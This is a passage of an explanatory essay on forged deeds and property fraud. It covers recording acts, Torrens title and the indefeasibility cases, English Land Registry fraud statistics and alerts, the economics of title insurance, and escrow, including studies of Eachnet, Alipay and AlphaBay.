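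The American colonies had already passed similar laws. In 1640 Massachusetts ordered people to record sales and mortgages, both to prevent fraudulent conveyances and to let buyers learn what claims others had on the land. Maryland's lawmakers considered an act for enrolling grants in 1638. By 1671, according to *Kilty's English Statutes* (1811), they admitted that the colony had long had no settled way of conveying land. In *Anonymous*, a Massachusetts case of 1770, an owner sold land to one buyer and then took another 50 pounds for it from a second buyer, who recorded first. The state's highest court later said in *Shaw v. Poor* (1827) that the main purpose of the registry act was to avoid "the evils of secret grants". Nova Scotia's recording act of 1789 copied the Middlesex complaint about secret conveyances almost word for word.

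In all these cases the seller owned the land and the deeds were genuine. Mettius Rufus had tried to stop the same fraud in Roman Egypt.

Ireland's *Registration of Deeds Act 1707* is the exception, because its opening words list "preventing forgeries" among its purposes. The Irish Parliament blamed Catholics in particular for these frauds. It had recently barred them from buying land, so it probably also wanted a register that would expose forbidden sales. The Act made forgery riskier by requiring the person registering to produce the deed itself at the office and one of the witnesses to swear to having seen the signing. A forger therefore needed an accomplice willing to commit perjury, much as under Justinian's rules.

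### What a recording office does with a forged deed

Suppose a forger poses as the owner of a house worth 300,000, signs the owner's name on a deed, and sells the house to an unsuspecting buyer who pays in full. The buyer takes the deed to the county recording office, where a clerk checks formalities, such as the fee and the notary's certificate, and files a copy without deciding whether the signature is genuine. The deed is void because only the owner could transfer the house and did not, and filing the deed does not make it valid. The owner keeps the house, and the buyer has a claim for 300,000 against a forger who has probably vanished.

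A forged deed is void, whereas a deed the owner was tricked into signing is voidable, which means it counts as valid until a court cancels it. An innocent person who buys from the fraudster before then normally keeps the house. After a forgery, later buyers have no such protection, however honest they are. However many times the house is resold, none of the buyers owns it, and the last one loses it when the original owner turns up. Only the passage of many years ends the owner's claim. Cushman (1937), in *Torrens Titles and Title Insurance*, described a Pennsylvania title as open to every defect in its recorded history.

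A search at the recording office is a source check, but it doesn't show whether the person who signed a deed owned the property. The office can confirm that it holds a deed from 1990 and that nobody has recorded a conflicting sale since. If the person who signed in 1990 wasn't the owner, a buyer could find that every document in the chain matches the official copy and still lose the house.

### Torrens and title by registration

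Robert Torrens had run customs at Port Adelaide before he promoted South Australia's Real Property Act of 1858. The Act's preamble describes the losses, heavy costs and confusion that complicated land law caused the colonists, but does not mention forgery. Every sale meant paying a lawyer to reread the old deeds, even if another lawyer had read them the year before. Cushman explains that the Act was modelled on shipping law, under which each ship had its own page in a register.

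Torrens gave each piece of land a page too. When the land came onto the register, an official examined the old deeds and issued a certificate naming the owner and listing any mortgages or other claims. Nobody had to read the old deeds again. To sell, the owner signed a transfer, and the buyer became the owner when the official entered the buyer's name. Garfield Barwick, Australia's chief justice, later called this "a system of title by registration". Fees went into an assurance fund to compensate anyone who wrongly lost land through the system.

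Torrens registration removes most of a forger's targets. Under deeds recording, a forged signature anywhere in the chain of title can defeat the current owner's claim. Once land is on a Torrens register, a forger has to get a new entry past the registrar, usually by impersonating the registered owner. A successful forgery is also worth more, because the entry can give the forger's customer real ownership.

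### From *Gibbs v Messer* to *Frazer v Walker*

Courts took decades to settle whether someone who dealt directly with a forger got that protection. In *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), a landowner in Victoria had left her certificates of title with a solicitor named Cresswell. Cresswell forged a transfer to "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist, and had Cameron registered as owner. He then borrowed money in Cameron's name from the McIntyres, who took a mortgage on the land. The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from the colonies, held that the mortgage was invalid even though it was registered. *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999) quotes Lord Watson's reason, that people who deal with a forger "do not transact on the faith of the register", but he added that they could pass a valid title on to someone else.

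Lawyers call a title indefeasible if an earlier owner's claim cannot overturn it. Lord Watson's rule defers indefeasibility by one step. In the example, the buyer who paid the forger would lose the house to the owner. If that buyer had already sold to a second honest buyer, the second would keep it.

The Privy Council changed course in a New Zealand case, *Frazer v Walker*, decided in December 1966 and reported in 1967. Mrs Frazer owned a property near Auckland jointly with her husband. She forged his signature on a mortgage to a couple named Radomski, who lent the money in good faith, and she didn't repay them. The Radomskis sold the property to Walker, who went onto the register about sixteen months after their mortgage had, according to the law review article *Indefeasibility of Title*. Mr Frazer, who had signed nothing, tried to get the property back and lost. The Privy Council held that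 registration protected the Radomskis immediately, although the mortgage was forged. A case-law website's summary of the case describes indefeasibility as an "immunity from attack by adverse claim". The protection has exceptions, and a registered owner who took part in the fraud can still lose the land.

Walker would have won under the old rule as well, because he bought from the Radomskis, not from the forger. The court therefore did not need to rule on whether the Radomskis' own title was good. Australia's High Court could have ignored that ruling, but it followed it in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971), accepting that even a void transfer can pass ownership once registered.

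Both rules are defensible. Under the deferred rule, the loss falls on the person who dealt with the forger and had the best chance of noticing that something was wrong. Under the immediate rule, a buyer can rely on registration without investigating the seller's signature, as Torrens wanted. However, a lender whose mortgage is guaranteed by registration has less reason to check who is borrowing. New South Wales and Queensland have since changed their laws so that a lender can lose a forged mortgage if it did not take reasonable steps to identify the borrower. New Zealand's Land Transfer Act 2017 lets a court return land to an owner who lost it if leaving the new owner in place would be manifestly unjust. Mr Frazer would probably still have lost under that Act, because Walker had done nothing wrong.

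### Who ends up with the house

England registers title too, but it treats a forged transfer as a mistake that officials or a court can correct. The Land Registration Act 2002 protects whichever innocent party is in possession. If the owner still lives in the house, officials or a court will usually restore the owner's name to the register. If the buyer has moved in, the buyer usually keeps the house, unless the buyer was careless or leaving the buyer's name on the register would be unjust. HM Land Registry, the government department that runs the register, then compensates the party who loses out.

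For the house worth 300,000, the outcomes are as follows. The forger is liable in every case, but can rarely pay.

| System | Who has the house | Who bears the 300,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deeds recording alone | Owner | Buyer |
| Recording plus title insurance for the buyer | Owner | Insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Torrens with immediate indefeasibility | Buyer | State fund, which compensates the owner |
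| England, owner still in possession | Usually the owner | State, which compensates the buyer |
| England, buyer in possession | Usually the buyer | State, which compensates the owner |

Title insurance helps the buyer as much as a state fund would, and the owner needs no compensation because they keep the house. Under the Torrens rule, an owner who did nothing wrong can lose a family home and be compensated with money. That works fairly well for an investment property, but it may not make up for losing a home of thirty years.

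Rising prices complicate the table. Suppose the fraud is discovered when the house is worth 400,000. If the owner gets the house back under English law, the buyer's compensation can reach 400,000, the value just before the correction. If the buyer keeps it, the owner's compensation for the house cannot exceed 300,000, its value at the time of the mistaken entry, leaving aside interest and costs. The state can also refuse to pay someone whose own fraud or carelessness caused the whole loss.

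English law can be generous to lenders. In 2015 the lender Swift won compensation for a forged mortgage it had granted to an impostor while the true owner was living in the house. According to HM Land Registry's *Recovering indemnity payments* (2017), a simple question to the occupier would have exposed the fraud, but Swift's failure to ask did not defeat its claim.

### The fund that one claim emptied

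California adopted a version of the Torrens system in 1897, and voters revived it with a new law in 1914. *Gill v. Johnson* (1937) describes how one family's loss reached the system's assurance fund. In October 1917, a man named Austin asked an Imperial County court to register his land and cancel a $55,000 trust deed (a kind of mortgage) on it, which he said the lender had obtained by fraud. Someone swore falsely that Austin had notified the lender. The lender didn't appear, so the court cancelled the debt and ordered a clean certificate. Austin sold the land the day after he received the certificate, and the Gills bought it from the next owner in February 1918.

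A week after the Gills bought the land, a federal lawsuit began to enforce the old trust deed. They defended their title for years and lost, and in 1927 the land was sold to pay the debt. The state certificate they had relied on did not bind a lender who had never heard of the case behind it. The Gills then claimed against the assurance fund, and after three earlier appeals, an appeal court upheld a judgment for $48,000. That was the value of the land when they lost it, and more than the $31,400 they had paid. The fraud involved a false oath about notice, not a forged deed, but the fund covered both.

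The judgment, with interest, emptied the fund and left it in debt, according to a draft report that California's State Lands Commission considered in 1952. The state had financed the fund with a one-time charge of 0.1 per cent of a property's assessed value when it was first registered. Ignoring investment income, a thousand properties had to join to cover the total loss of one property of the same assessed value. Land prices also rose while contributions stayed fixed, so later claims were likely to be larger than the fund had planned for. By June 1952 the deficit was $7,921.21.

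The commission blamed the Gill litigation for ending new registrations almost completely. Counties issued only four original certificates between 1937 and 1949. But the system had other weaknesses. Courts had allowed several kinds of claim to override a certificate, so cautious buyers still examined the old records. Banks wanted title insurance before they would lend on registered land, so owners paid for both registration and insurance. When the fund failed to meet its debts, around 70,000 properties were on the register, and their owners had a state guarantee with no money to pay claims. California abolished the system a few years later.

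### What forgery costs the English register

HM Land Registry backs its guarantee with government money, so a single claim cannot exhaust it as one did in California. In the year to March 2026, it paid £932,886, including legal costs, on five fraud and forgery claims, according to the claims appendix in its annual report (HM Land Registry, 2026). The largest payment was £580,183, for a forged transfer of an entire property. *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (HM Land Registry, 2025) reports four such payments the year before, totalling £398,964. The department had put the cost of forgeries over the ten years to early 2017 at about £55 million, so both totals are far below the earlier average of about £5.5 million a year.

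The recent total is about 19 pence for every £100 that HM Land Registry collected in fees, and it is tiny compared with the value of registered property, which the registry puts at nearly £9 trillion. The total could rise quickly, though, because a few expensive houses can account for most of it, and victims may take years to notice a fraud. In 2025-26 the registry received nine new fraud claims with a stated value of about £6 million, though claimants often receive less than they ask for. The registry also holds £33.7 million to cover errors and frauds that it thinks have already happened but have not yet been reported.

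Few people try this kind of fraud. In 2024-25 the registry identified 86 fraudulent applications out of 4,429,092, about 1 in 51,500. Even if it missed ten for every one it caught, the rate would be about 1 in 4,700. *Property hijacking prompts need for better homeowner ID verification* (Ahmed, 2026) reports 55 cases for the following year, based on a freedom of information request by the consultancy Novus Strategy. The two counts may use different definitions, so they do not show that fraud fell. Novus Strategy's AI specialist, Peter Gatenby, warned that AI could make impersonation more convincing. The registry's figures do not yet show a surge, but payments would lag behind one.

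One group of fraudsters can account for a large share of a year's cases. After a report of suspicious activity at several addresses, investigators found people using false names on 29 applications in London and the South East. The registry cancelled the applications, and in April 2025 a court sentenced the main offender to ten years in prison.

### Telling the owner

England once gave owners a paper land certificate, which a forger usually needed in order to sell. The 2002 Act ended those certificates, which makes it more important for the registry to reach the real owner by a route the forger does not control. Its Property Alert service, started in the 2010s, sends subscribers a free email when someone applies to change the register for a property they have chosen to watch. The alert is a second channel, like the crier Bologna's registrars sent to a sick man's street.

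Property Alert has worked in at least some cases. The owners of a bungalow received an alert that someone had applied to transfer it for £360,000, well below local prices. They went to the property and found new locks and a For Sale sign, and the registry cancelled the application. An alert about an application can come too late for the buyer, because buyers normally pay before they apply for registration. Property Alert also notifies owners of the official search that a buyer's lawyer makes shortly before payment, which gives an attentive owner a chance to object in time.

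Active accounts passed 770,000 in late 2024, according to HM Land Registry's *Keeping a close eye on your property helps us prevent potential fraud* (2024), and 900,000 by March 2026. The register contains more than 26 million titles, so most owners probably don't use the service, although one account can cover several properties. New sign-ups peaked at 178,086 in 2022 and were just over 100,000 in each of the next two years, according to LandlordZONE's *Landlords urged to join fight against property title scams*.

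The registry cites individual successes as evidence that alerts help, but it does not compare fraud rates on watched and unwatched properties. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who sign up are probably more careful in other ways. Fraud is also so rare that a reliable trial would need a very large number of properties. The main argument for alerts is that an email is almost free, while stopping one forged transfer can save hundreds of thousands of pounds. The registry could automatically enrol every owner for whom it has a working email address, including those who never think about fraud.

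Owners can also ask for a counter-fraud restriction, known as Form LL, on their title. The registry will then not enter a sale or mortgage until a lawyer certifies that the person signing is the registered owner. The restriction adds delay and expense when the real owner wants to sell, and it depends on the lawyer checking identity well.

### Arruñada's case for registries, and the replies

Benito Arruñada, an economist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, has done much to explain why governments run land registers. His *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* (2003) begins with a conflict between owners and buyers. Property rights hold against everyone, so nobody can take a person's land without that person's consent. This protects owners but makes buying risky, because a buyer may need the consent of people who are hard to find, such as an unpaid lender or an earlier owner. If the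 law favoured buyers instead, owners could lose their land to anyone able to fake a sale.

Registers reduce this conflict by organising the necessary consents. Recording makes claims public but leaves the buyer's advisers and title insurers to work out whose consent is missing. Under title registration, an official checks that everyone affected has agreed before changing the entry, so the buyer can safely rely on it. Arruñada develops the argument in *Institutional Foundations of Impersonal Exchange* (2012), where he connects registers with trade between strangers.

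Arruñada concludes that buyers and sellers should be free to choose their own lawyers but not their own registrar. A registrar protects people who are absent from the deal and pay no fees, such as the owner in the forgery example. If registrars competed for customers, the parties could choose the least demanding one.

He thinks recording with title insurance, title registration and purely private conveyancing can all do a similar job, and that which one works best depends partly on the number of sales and how far people can trust the government.

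The main objection to the cost of registration is that it includes a thorough examination even of land that will not be sold for decades. HM Land Registry had about 6,360 staff in 2025-26, and 587,000 applications were still waiting at the end of the year, but its fees cover its costs. A recording office is cheaper to run, but its users also pay for private searches and insurance when they buy land, often again at every sale, so comparing the two offices' budgets would unfairly favour recording. California's arrangement was worse than either system alone because owners paid for both registration and insurance. The State Lands Commission estimated the public loss on the system at more than $100,000 a year.

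Officials also make mistakes, which matter more when the entry confers ownership. In 2025-26, 770 of the 775 claims that HM Land Registry paid did not involve fraud. They cost about £1.5 million, more than one and a half times the cost of the fraud claims. Most of the 770 were small claims, for things like lost documents or wrong details in a copy. These figures support Arruñada more than his critics, since compensating for official error cost the registry about 30 pence per £100 of fees. But HM Land Registry is experienced and well funded, and a new or neglected registry could do much worse.

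Corruption is a harder problem for title registration than for deeds recording. A bribed clerk in a deeds office can lose a document or file a false one, but cannot make a forged deed valid. In a title registry, the clerk can put an accomplice's name on the register, and an honest person who buys from the accomplice may keep the house. About one in five people who had used land services told Transparency International's 2013 *Global Corruption Barometer* that they had paid a bribe. An official who accepts a bribe for faster service may also accept one for a false entry, though the two are different. Bologna guarded against such corruption by lodging copies with two convents.

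## Title insurance: search, defence and payment, 1868 to 2026

Under American recording law, an honest buyer who pays a forger usually loses the money and never owns the house. Title insurance shifts that loss to a company for a single premium. The business grew out of a case that involved an unpaid debt but no forgery.

### *Watson v. Muirhead*

In January 1860 Charles Muirhead, a Philadelphia conveyancer who prepared property transfers, offered some ground rents to Cavender, who was buying for Mark Watson. A ground rent was the right to collect a fixed yearly payment from a piece of land. According to the trial evidence in OpenJurist's *57 Pa*, Cavender objected that three working days were not enough to search the title. Muirhead replied that he had already made the searches and had lent them to someone who was drawing up other deeds. Cavender handed over a cheque that included $1,400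 for Watson's ground rent, and did not read the searches when they arrived.

They listed a judgment that a creditor named Howland had obtained against an insurance company, a former owner of the ground rent. A judgment could create a lien, which lets a creditor have property sold to pay a debt, but the court had not fixed an amount for this one and had later reopened the matter. When the ground rents changed hands the year before, Muirhead had shown the judgment to a lawyer, Henry Wharton, who concluded that it created no lien on the property. Wharton had a stake in that earlier sale, which was meant to pay off another debt he was collecting. Howland won a verdict in December 1860. Eleven months later the sheriff sold the ground rent to pay it, and Watson lost everything he had paid.

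Watson sued Muirhead, a conveyancer, for negligence. The jury found for Muirhead, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Watson v. Muirhead* in February 1868. Justice Sharswood held conveyancers to the same standard as lawyers and doctors, who are not liable for every mistake. Muirhead had consulted eminent counsel on a point that the court settled only later. Sharswood wrote that making him pay would drive prudent people out of "a vocation environed with such perils".

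The industry's histories simplify this. The insurance group FNF says Muirhead searched the title for Watson, but that was in dispute. The trial judge told the jury that the evidence fitted at least as well with Muirhead having assured Cavender that no new search was needed, and Muirhead had charged only for drawing up the deed. The trade publisher October Research's *Land, Title and Ownership in America at 250* (2025) says Watson lost his money despite doing everything right, which overlooks the searches his agent never read.

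The trial judge also remarked that a conveyancer does not guarantee titles, and that nobody would readily take on such a liability for the usual fee. Title insurers sell that guarantee for a larger fee. A Pennsylvania corporation law of 1874 allowed companies to insure titles, and in March 1876 the conveyancer Joshua Morris and several colleagues met to found the Real Estate Title Insurance Company of Philadelphia. Its first policy, for $1,500, went to Morris's aunt. *Philadelphia Fact* (2015), from the American Land Title Association, the industry's trade body, presents the 1874 law as a result of the Watson case. That may be right, but the law came six years after the case.

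First American's *History of Title Insurance* quotes the founders as saying they wanted to protect buyers and lenders from "defective title, liens and encumbrances". They did not mention forgery, but a buyer hurt by a forged deed had an even weaker claim against a conveyancer than Watson had. Howland's judgment was in the public records, but even a perfect search would miss a forged signature in an old deed, so no one would have been negligent.

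### How a policy works

Suppose someone buys the 300,000 house from the earlier example, this time from its real owner. The insurer or its agent first searches the public records for old deeds, mortgages, judgments and unpaid taxes. Agents issued about 94% of American title policies in 2025, according to figures in *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a yearly review by NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

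The next step is to fix the problems the search found, which the industry calls curative work. If there is an unpaid mortgage, the agent arranges to pay it off from the purchase price. If a former owner's widow never signed away her share, someone has to find her and get her signature. The insurer lists problems that nobody can fix as exceptions, which the policy does not cover.

The standard owner's policy (ALTA, 2021) covers losses caused by forgery, fraud, impersonation, false powers of attorney and faulty notarization, including notarization by video. It excludes defects that the buyer created, agreed to, or knew about and did not disclose to the insurer. Without these exclusions, a forger's accomplice could buy the house, insure the title and collect on the policy.

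If someone later claims that a signature from 1990 was forged, the owner must tell the insurer promptly. The insurer then chooses a lawyer and pays for the defence. It can also go to court to establish the owner's title, and can appeal if it loses. If the claimant wins, the insurer pays for the owner's loss up to the policy amount, normally the purchase price. A buyer who paid 300,000 for a house now worth 400,000 would normally get no more than 300,000, whereas HM Land Registry might pay the full 400,000.

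The owner pays once, and the cover lasts as long as the owner or the owner's heirs keep the property. It does not pass to the next buyer, who needs a new policy. A mortgage lender usually requires a separate policy, which protects only the lender.

### Forgeries after the purchase

The standard policy insures the title as it stood on the day the policy took effect, so it excludes defects that arise later. If a forger faked a deed in 1990 and an honest buyer bought the house in 2015, the buyer's policy covers the loss. If an impostor poses as that buyer in 2026 and sells the house, the policy does not cover it. The forged deed is void and the owner keeps the house, but the owner has to pay for a court case to clear the record. The person who bought from the impostor has lost the purchase price and can recover it only through a policy bought for the 2026 sale.

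According to the State Bar of Michigan, ALTA introduced a broader homeowner's policy in 1998 that also covers forgery and impersonation after the purchase, but it isn't available in every state. In August 2025 ALTA published two endorsements, which are additions to a standard policy, to fill the gap. A buyer can add ALTA 49 to a new policy, and an existing owner can add ALTA 49.1 to an old one. Both cover forged deeds and mortgages that someone impersonating the insured owner records after the cover begins. To provide this cover, the insurer promises in ALTA (2025) not to rely on the policy's exclusion for later defects. The endorsements do not increase the maximum payment.

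ALTA (2026) explains that it kept the endorsements narrow so that regulators would be more likely to accept them in states that don't allow the homeowner's policy. They are available only to individuals and family estate-planning trusts that own a one- to four-family house. Stewart Title's *Guideline* (2025) also requires the owner, or a beneficiary of the trust, to live there when the cover starts. Vacant land and rented houses therefore don't qualify, although impostors often target them because the owner isn't there to notice.

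Iowa Title Guaranty's *Forgery—New Owner's Certificate—Residential* (2025) sets out the state title programme's conditions for the ALTA 49 endorsement, which covers future forgeries. The buyer must sign a notarized affidavit and subscribe to the county's fraud alerts, with each owner's name spelled exactly as it appears on the certificate. The alerts help catch someone who later poses as the buyer, so the insurer, which would have to pay for such a forgery, has a reason to require them. The programme also requires a letter to the seller at the address in the county assessor's records. The letter guards against a different fraud by helping to show whether the person selling now is the real owner.

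### The Milliman studies

The best figures on what forgery costs insurers come from two studies by the actuarial firm Milliman. ALTA commissioned both, and its members supplied the data, which Milliman did not audit. ALTA has an interest in the results, and when it released the first study, it used the findings to argue against letting mortgage lenders go without title insurance.

Milliman's *Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance Industry* (2024) covered 127,228 claims on residential policies issued from 2013 to 2022. The industry as a whole recorded 203,181 claims on policies from those years and another 249,500 on older ones. Fraud and forgery accounted for 21% of the money insurers spent on claims. The average fraud or forgery claim cost $143,518, including $36,586 in legal and investigation costs. Other claims averaged $26,328.

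These figures imply that fraud and forgery made up only about one in twenty of the claims that cost anything, though they accounted for 21% of the costs. Claims in the sample cost about $1.7 billion over the decade, and 21% of that would pay for roughly 2,500 average fraud claims.

Milliman also reported that fraud and forgery's share of claims in one category, called basic risks, rose from 19% for policies issued in 2013–2020 to 27% for 2021 and 44% for 2022. Milliman linked the increase to impersonation and phishing, which is plausible, but insurers learn about only around a tenth of a policy year's eventual losses within the first twelve months. If impostors come to light faster than forgotten heirs, fraud would make up a larger share of the early claims in any year. The study also ends before most of the image and voice generators now in use existed, so it offers little evidence about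 AI.

Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025) analysed a larger set of 161,934 claims, on policies issued from 2014 to 2023, and separated purchases from refinancing. Fraud and forgery accounted for 40.3% of claim costs on refinancing and 19.6% on purchases. The average refinancing fraud cost $206,976, about a third of it for defence. Refinancing suits an impostor because a new loan provides cash without anyone having to move out.

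The 161,934 claims include purchases, and Milliman does not state how many came from refinancing. The opening of ALTA's *Mortgage Refinances Have Significant Fraud Risks, Study Shows* (2025) gives the 40% as a share of all title insurers' losses, but it is a share of refinancing losses only. The first average, $143,518, also includes purchases, so comparing it with the second, $206,976, does not show that fraud became more expensive.

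### When a premium can absorb more forgery

Insurance can cover losses that nobody could have detected, as long as they stay rare enough for honest customers' premiums to cover them. In an invented example where one policy in 5,000 leads to a forgery loss of $143,000, the expected cost is $28.60 per policy. If forgeries succeeded ten times as often, it would be $286.

The actual cost of fraud and forgery is probably lower than $28.60 per policy. NAIC puts all claims at about $53 per policy in 2025, including legal costs, against an average premium of $1,367. If fraud and forgery accounted for 21% of that $53, as in Milliman's first study, they would cost about $11 per policy, equivalent to one average loss per 13,000 policies. This estimate is rough because NAIC's figure includes commercial property and Milliman's does not.

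A tenfold rise from $11 would add about $100 to the cost of each policy. Across the 13.6 million policies issued in 2025, that comes to about $1.4 billion, slightly more than the industry's profit for the year. Insurers could not cover that from profits for long, but they could recover it by raising the average premium by about 7%, which home buyers would reluctantly pay. Insurance can therefore withstand a large increase in forgery, provided insurers anticipate it.

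Insurers can try to prevent forgery instead of raising prices, and at some point prevention becomes cheaper. Suppose a stricter identity check costs $50 per policy and stops half of all forgery losses (these figures are also invented).

| Policies per forgery loss | Expected cost per policy | Saved by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | $11 | $5.50 |
| 5,000 | $28.60 | $14.30 |
| 1,430 | $100 | $50 |
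| 500 | $286 | $143 |

If losses occur on fewer than about one in 1,430 policies, it is cheaper to skip the check and pay the claims. Above that rate, skipping the check costs an insurer more, and its rivals can undercut it. Checks that cost almost nothing, such as Iowa's letter, are worthwhile at much lower loss rates. A $2 letter that stops only a fifth of forgery losses pays for itself when those losses average $11 per policy.

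Raising prices works less well when the insurer has already sold the cover. A standard policy covers only forgeries that happened before it began, so if forgery becomes cheaper next year, the insurer can charge more for next year's policies. The homeowner's policy and the ALTA 49 endorsements cover forgeries for as long as the owner keeps the house, and the owner has already paid. An insurer that sells an endorsement in 2026 therefore has to guess how easy it will be to impersonate a homeowner in 2046.

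Iowa Title Guaranty's *Affordable Title Fraud Coverage for Your Home* gives a one-time price of $175 for this cover. Ignoring running costs, the price paid by 820 owners would cover one average fraud claim. If owners stay for twenty years, that is one claim a year for every 16,400 owners. Clearing a forged deed from the record should cost less than the average claim because the owner keeps the house, which leaves some margin. Known fraudulent applications to the English register are far rarer than that rate, although American counties check documents less strictly before filing them.

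Cheaper forgery could also concentrate losses. If a method gets past one company's checks, the same forgers can keep using it until someone notices. A premium based on average losses over the past decade would then be too low from the first month.

### The argument over loss ratios

The usual complaint about title insurance is that so little of the premium goes on claims. NAIC puts the industry's net loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and handling them, at 4.4% in 2025. Homeowners' insurers paid out about 70% between 2013 and 2022, according to Milliman. ALTA's figures for title insurance are similar to NAIC's. MBA NewsLink's *Title Insurance Premium Volume Grows 14%* reports $18.5 billion in premiums and just over $667 million in claims paid in 2025, or 3.6%. For the first quarter of 2026, ALTA (2026) reports $4.5 billion in premiums and nearly $151 million in claims, about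 3.4%.

The industry replies that it spends the money on prevention. Unlike most insurers, which cover future events, a title insurer mostly covers past ones, so it can look for problems and fix them before it issues the policy. ALTA's *Average Title Insurance Claim Cost for Fraud and Forgery is $143,000* (2024) cites research that an ordinary transaction takes about 22 hours of work and a difficult one 45. Claims figures leave out old mortgages paid off before closing. The industry also points out that its expenses and claims totalled 102.8% of premiums in 2025, which makes it look as if insurers lose money on each policy.

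Title insurers make a profit because they earn fees and investment income as well as premiums. NAIC reports a net profit of $1.3 billion for 2025, a 22.2% return on the industry's capital. ALTA's *2025 Full-year Title Insurance Industry Market Share Executive Summary* (2026) puts the profit at $1.168 billion, the fifth-highest in the industry's history.

A low loss ratio alone does not show whether prevention works well or customers pay too much. Some of the expense certainly pays for useful work. But 72.6% of the operating expenses in NAIC's review went to agents, who search titles and clear defects but also find customers and sell policies, and the total does not show how much each activity cost. The American Academy of Actuaries has been studying what drives these expenses and plans to publish its results. When it described the work to state regulators in June 2026, stakeholders suggested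 further review of topics including automation, economies of scale and profit margins.

The prevention argument is weakest for forgery. According to both Milliman studies, a search of public records cannot easily find fraud or forgery, so most of those 22 hours do little to stop an impostor. For this risk, customers are mainly paying for a defence and a payout, which at about $11 per policy are a small part of the total they pay. Spending more on identity checks would strengthen the industry's case.

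Who should pay for those checks is unsettled. In June 2026 ALTA and the fraud-prevention company CertifID briefed state regulators on impersonation, synthetic identities and AI-enabled schemes, according to NAIC's *Title Insurance (C) Working Group Summary Report* (2026). They asked for clarity on how to treat the cost of fraud prevention. An agent usually earns nothing unless the sale closes, while the insurer bears most of the cost if the seller is an impostor. So an insurer that wants stricter checks may have to require them, as Iowa does, and accept losing some agents to less demanding rivals.

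### What money cannot repair

A payout can cover the price of a house bought from an impostor, but the buyer still has to move out and may lose the neighbourhood, a child's school and months of work on the place. The standard policy insures only buildings that stood on the land when the cover began, so an extension built the following year is not insured.

Owners who keep their homes also lose time, since insurance pays the lawyer but doesn't speed up the case. While the dispute continues, the forged deed stays on record, and few people will buy the property or lend against it. The insurer can also require the owner to hand over emails and financial records and answer questions under oath.

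The forger keeps the money unless the police or the insurer recovers it. Insurance spreads the loss among honest buyers but doesn't make the crime less profitable, so someone still has to stop the payment or catch the impostor before the sale closes.

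## Escrow: holding money until conditions are met

Title insurance pays after a buyer's money has gone to the wrong person. Escrow works earlier, by holding the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. Without it, a buyer who pays first or a seller who signs over the house first may get nothing in return, even if no one forges anything.

### A deed in a third person's hands

English common law let a seller hand a signed deed to a third person, who gave it to the buyer once the buyer had met a condition, usually payment. *Conditional delivery*, a chapter of a treatise on property law, cites English case reports from the reigns of Henry IV and Henry VI, so the practice goes back at least to the early fifteenth century. American courts kept the rule. In *Skinner v. Baker* (1875), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the seller owns the land until the buyer meets the condition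 and receives the deed. The Arkansas Supreme Court added in *Ford v. Moody* (1925) that ownership doesn't pass even if the buyer gets the deed before meeting the condition. Williston's *The Law Of Contracts* applies the same rule to a buyer who obtained the deed by fraud.

The rule protects a seller from a cheating buyer but does little against a forger, who doesn't need the seller's real deed. Escrow's protection against forgery is incidental. The wait gives people time to check documents, a neutral holder has less reason than either party to overlook a problem, and the holder can compare unexpected requests with the written conditions.

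### Escrow companies in California

In much of the eastern United States, lawyers hold the money during a house sale, while in California specialist companies took on much of this work. Wilshire Escrow's *Our History* describes how the Los Angeles firm, founded in 1944, grew with the post-war housing boom. Its staff once opened 4,000 escrows in one subdivision, and sometimes took 100 a day at card tables set up beside the new houses.

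California's present Escrow Law dates from 1951, according to LegalFina. To get a licence, a company must post a bond, pass background checks on its owners and managers, and employ a manager with at least five years' experience. The escrow officers who decide whether to send the money need no licence, course or examination. firsttuesday's *Escrow services rendered* adds that some real estate brokers can run escrows without this licence, which makes the escrow holder less neutral.

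### Escrow between strangers online

Online shopping creates the same standoff between people who will probably never meet. *More Trusting, Less Trust* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied Eachnet, which handled nearly 90% of China's online sales between individuals from 1999 to 2003. Few people had credit cards, and the site had no secure payment system. When a buyer and seller lived in different cities, the buyer usually paid first and had to trust the seller to send the goods.

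From October 2001, Eachnet guaranteed cheated buyers refunds of up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of sales. In September 2002 it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100. Where the guarantee was more generous, sellers received worse feedback and more official warnings, fewer listings ended in a sale, and the market grew more slowly. Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, and the higher prices attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones.

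Alibaba created Alipay in 2004 for its shopping site Taobao. According to O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market*, Alipay held each payment until the shopper received the order, while PayPal paid the merchant when the buyer ordered. Under a refund guarantee, a dishonest seller keeps the buyer's money unless the platform recovers it, whereas under escrow the seller isn't paid until the buyer confirms delivery. That should make cheating less attractive, though Cai and colleagues did not test escrow. Taobao overtook Eachnet, but it also charged sellers no listing fees, so we can't tell from its growth how much Alipay contributed.

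The most detailed measurement of escrow comes from an illegal market. In *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) analysed 466,714 sales on AlphaBay, a dark-web site where sellers could either offer escrow or demand payment in advance. They compared listings by the same seller from about the same time and found that those offering escrow had 5.4 fewer sales each, where the average was about 15. Escrow was associated with more sales only for purchases above about $1,100.

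Andrei and colleagues suggest that a seller's reputation is enough for small purchases, and that escrow may even weaken trust between regular customers and sellers. On an expensive order, a seller could gain more from cheating once than from keeping a good reputation. Buyers also had reasons to distrust this escrow, since the site's administrators could steal the deposits and the police could seize them. Sellers may have demanded advance payment for the drugs they expected to sell best. Still, the result suggests that people want escrow mostly when the sum is large and they don't expect to deal with each other again, as in most house sales.

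### One sale, step by step

When a buyer agrees to pay 300,000 for a house, mostly with a loan, the escrow agent's conditions protect that money against forgery only if each one depends on something a forger can't supply.

The sale begins with written instructions, signed by the buyer and seller, that set the price, the deadline and the documents each must provide. The stated price could be false. The buyer and seller might secretly agree on 260,000 and sign an amendment giving the buyer a credit of 40,000, so that the lender lends against a higher price than the buyer is paying. The California Department of Business Oversight (2019) told agents to send the lender any amendment that changes the amount or form of payment, even if the lender hasn't asked. To stop a forged amendment, the agent can refuse any change until both parties have confirmed it separately.

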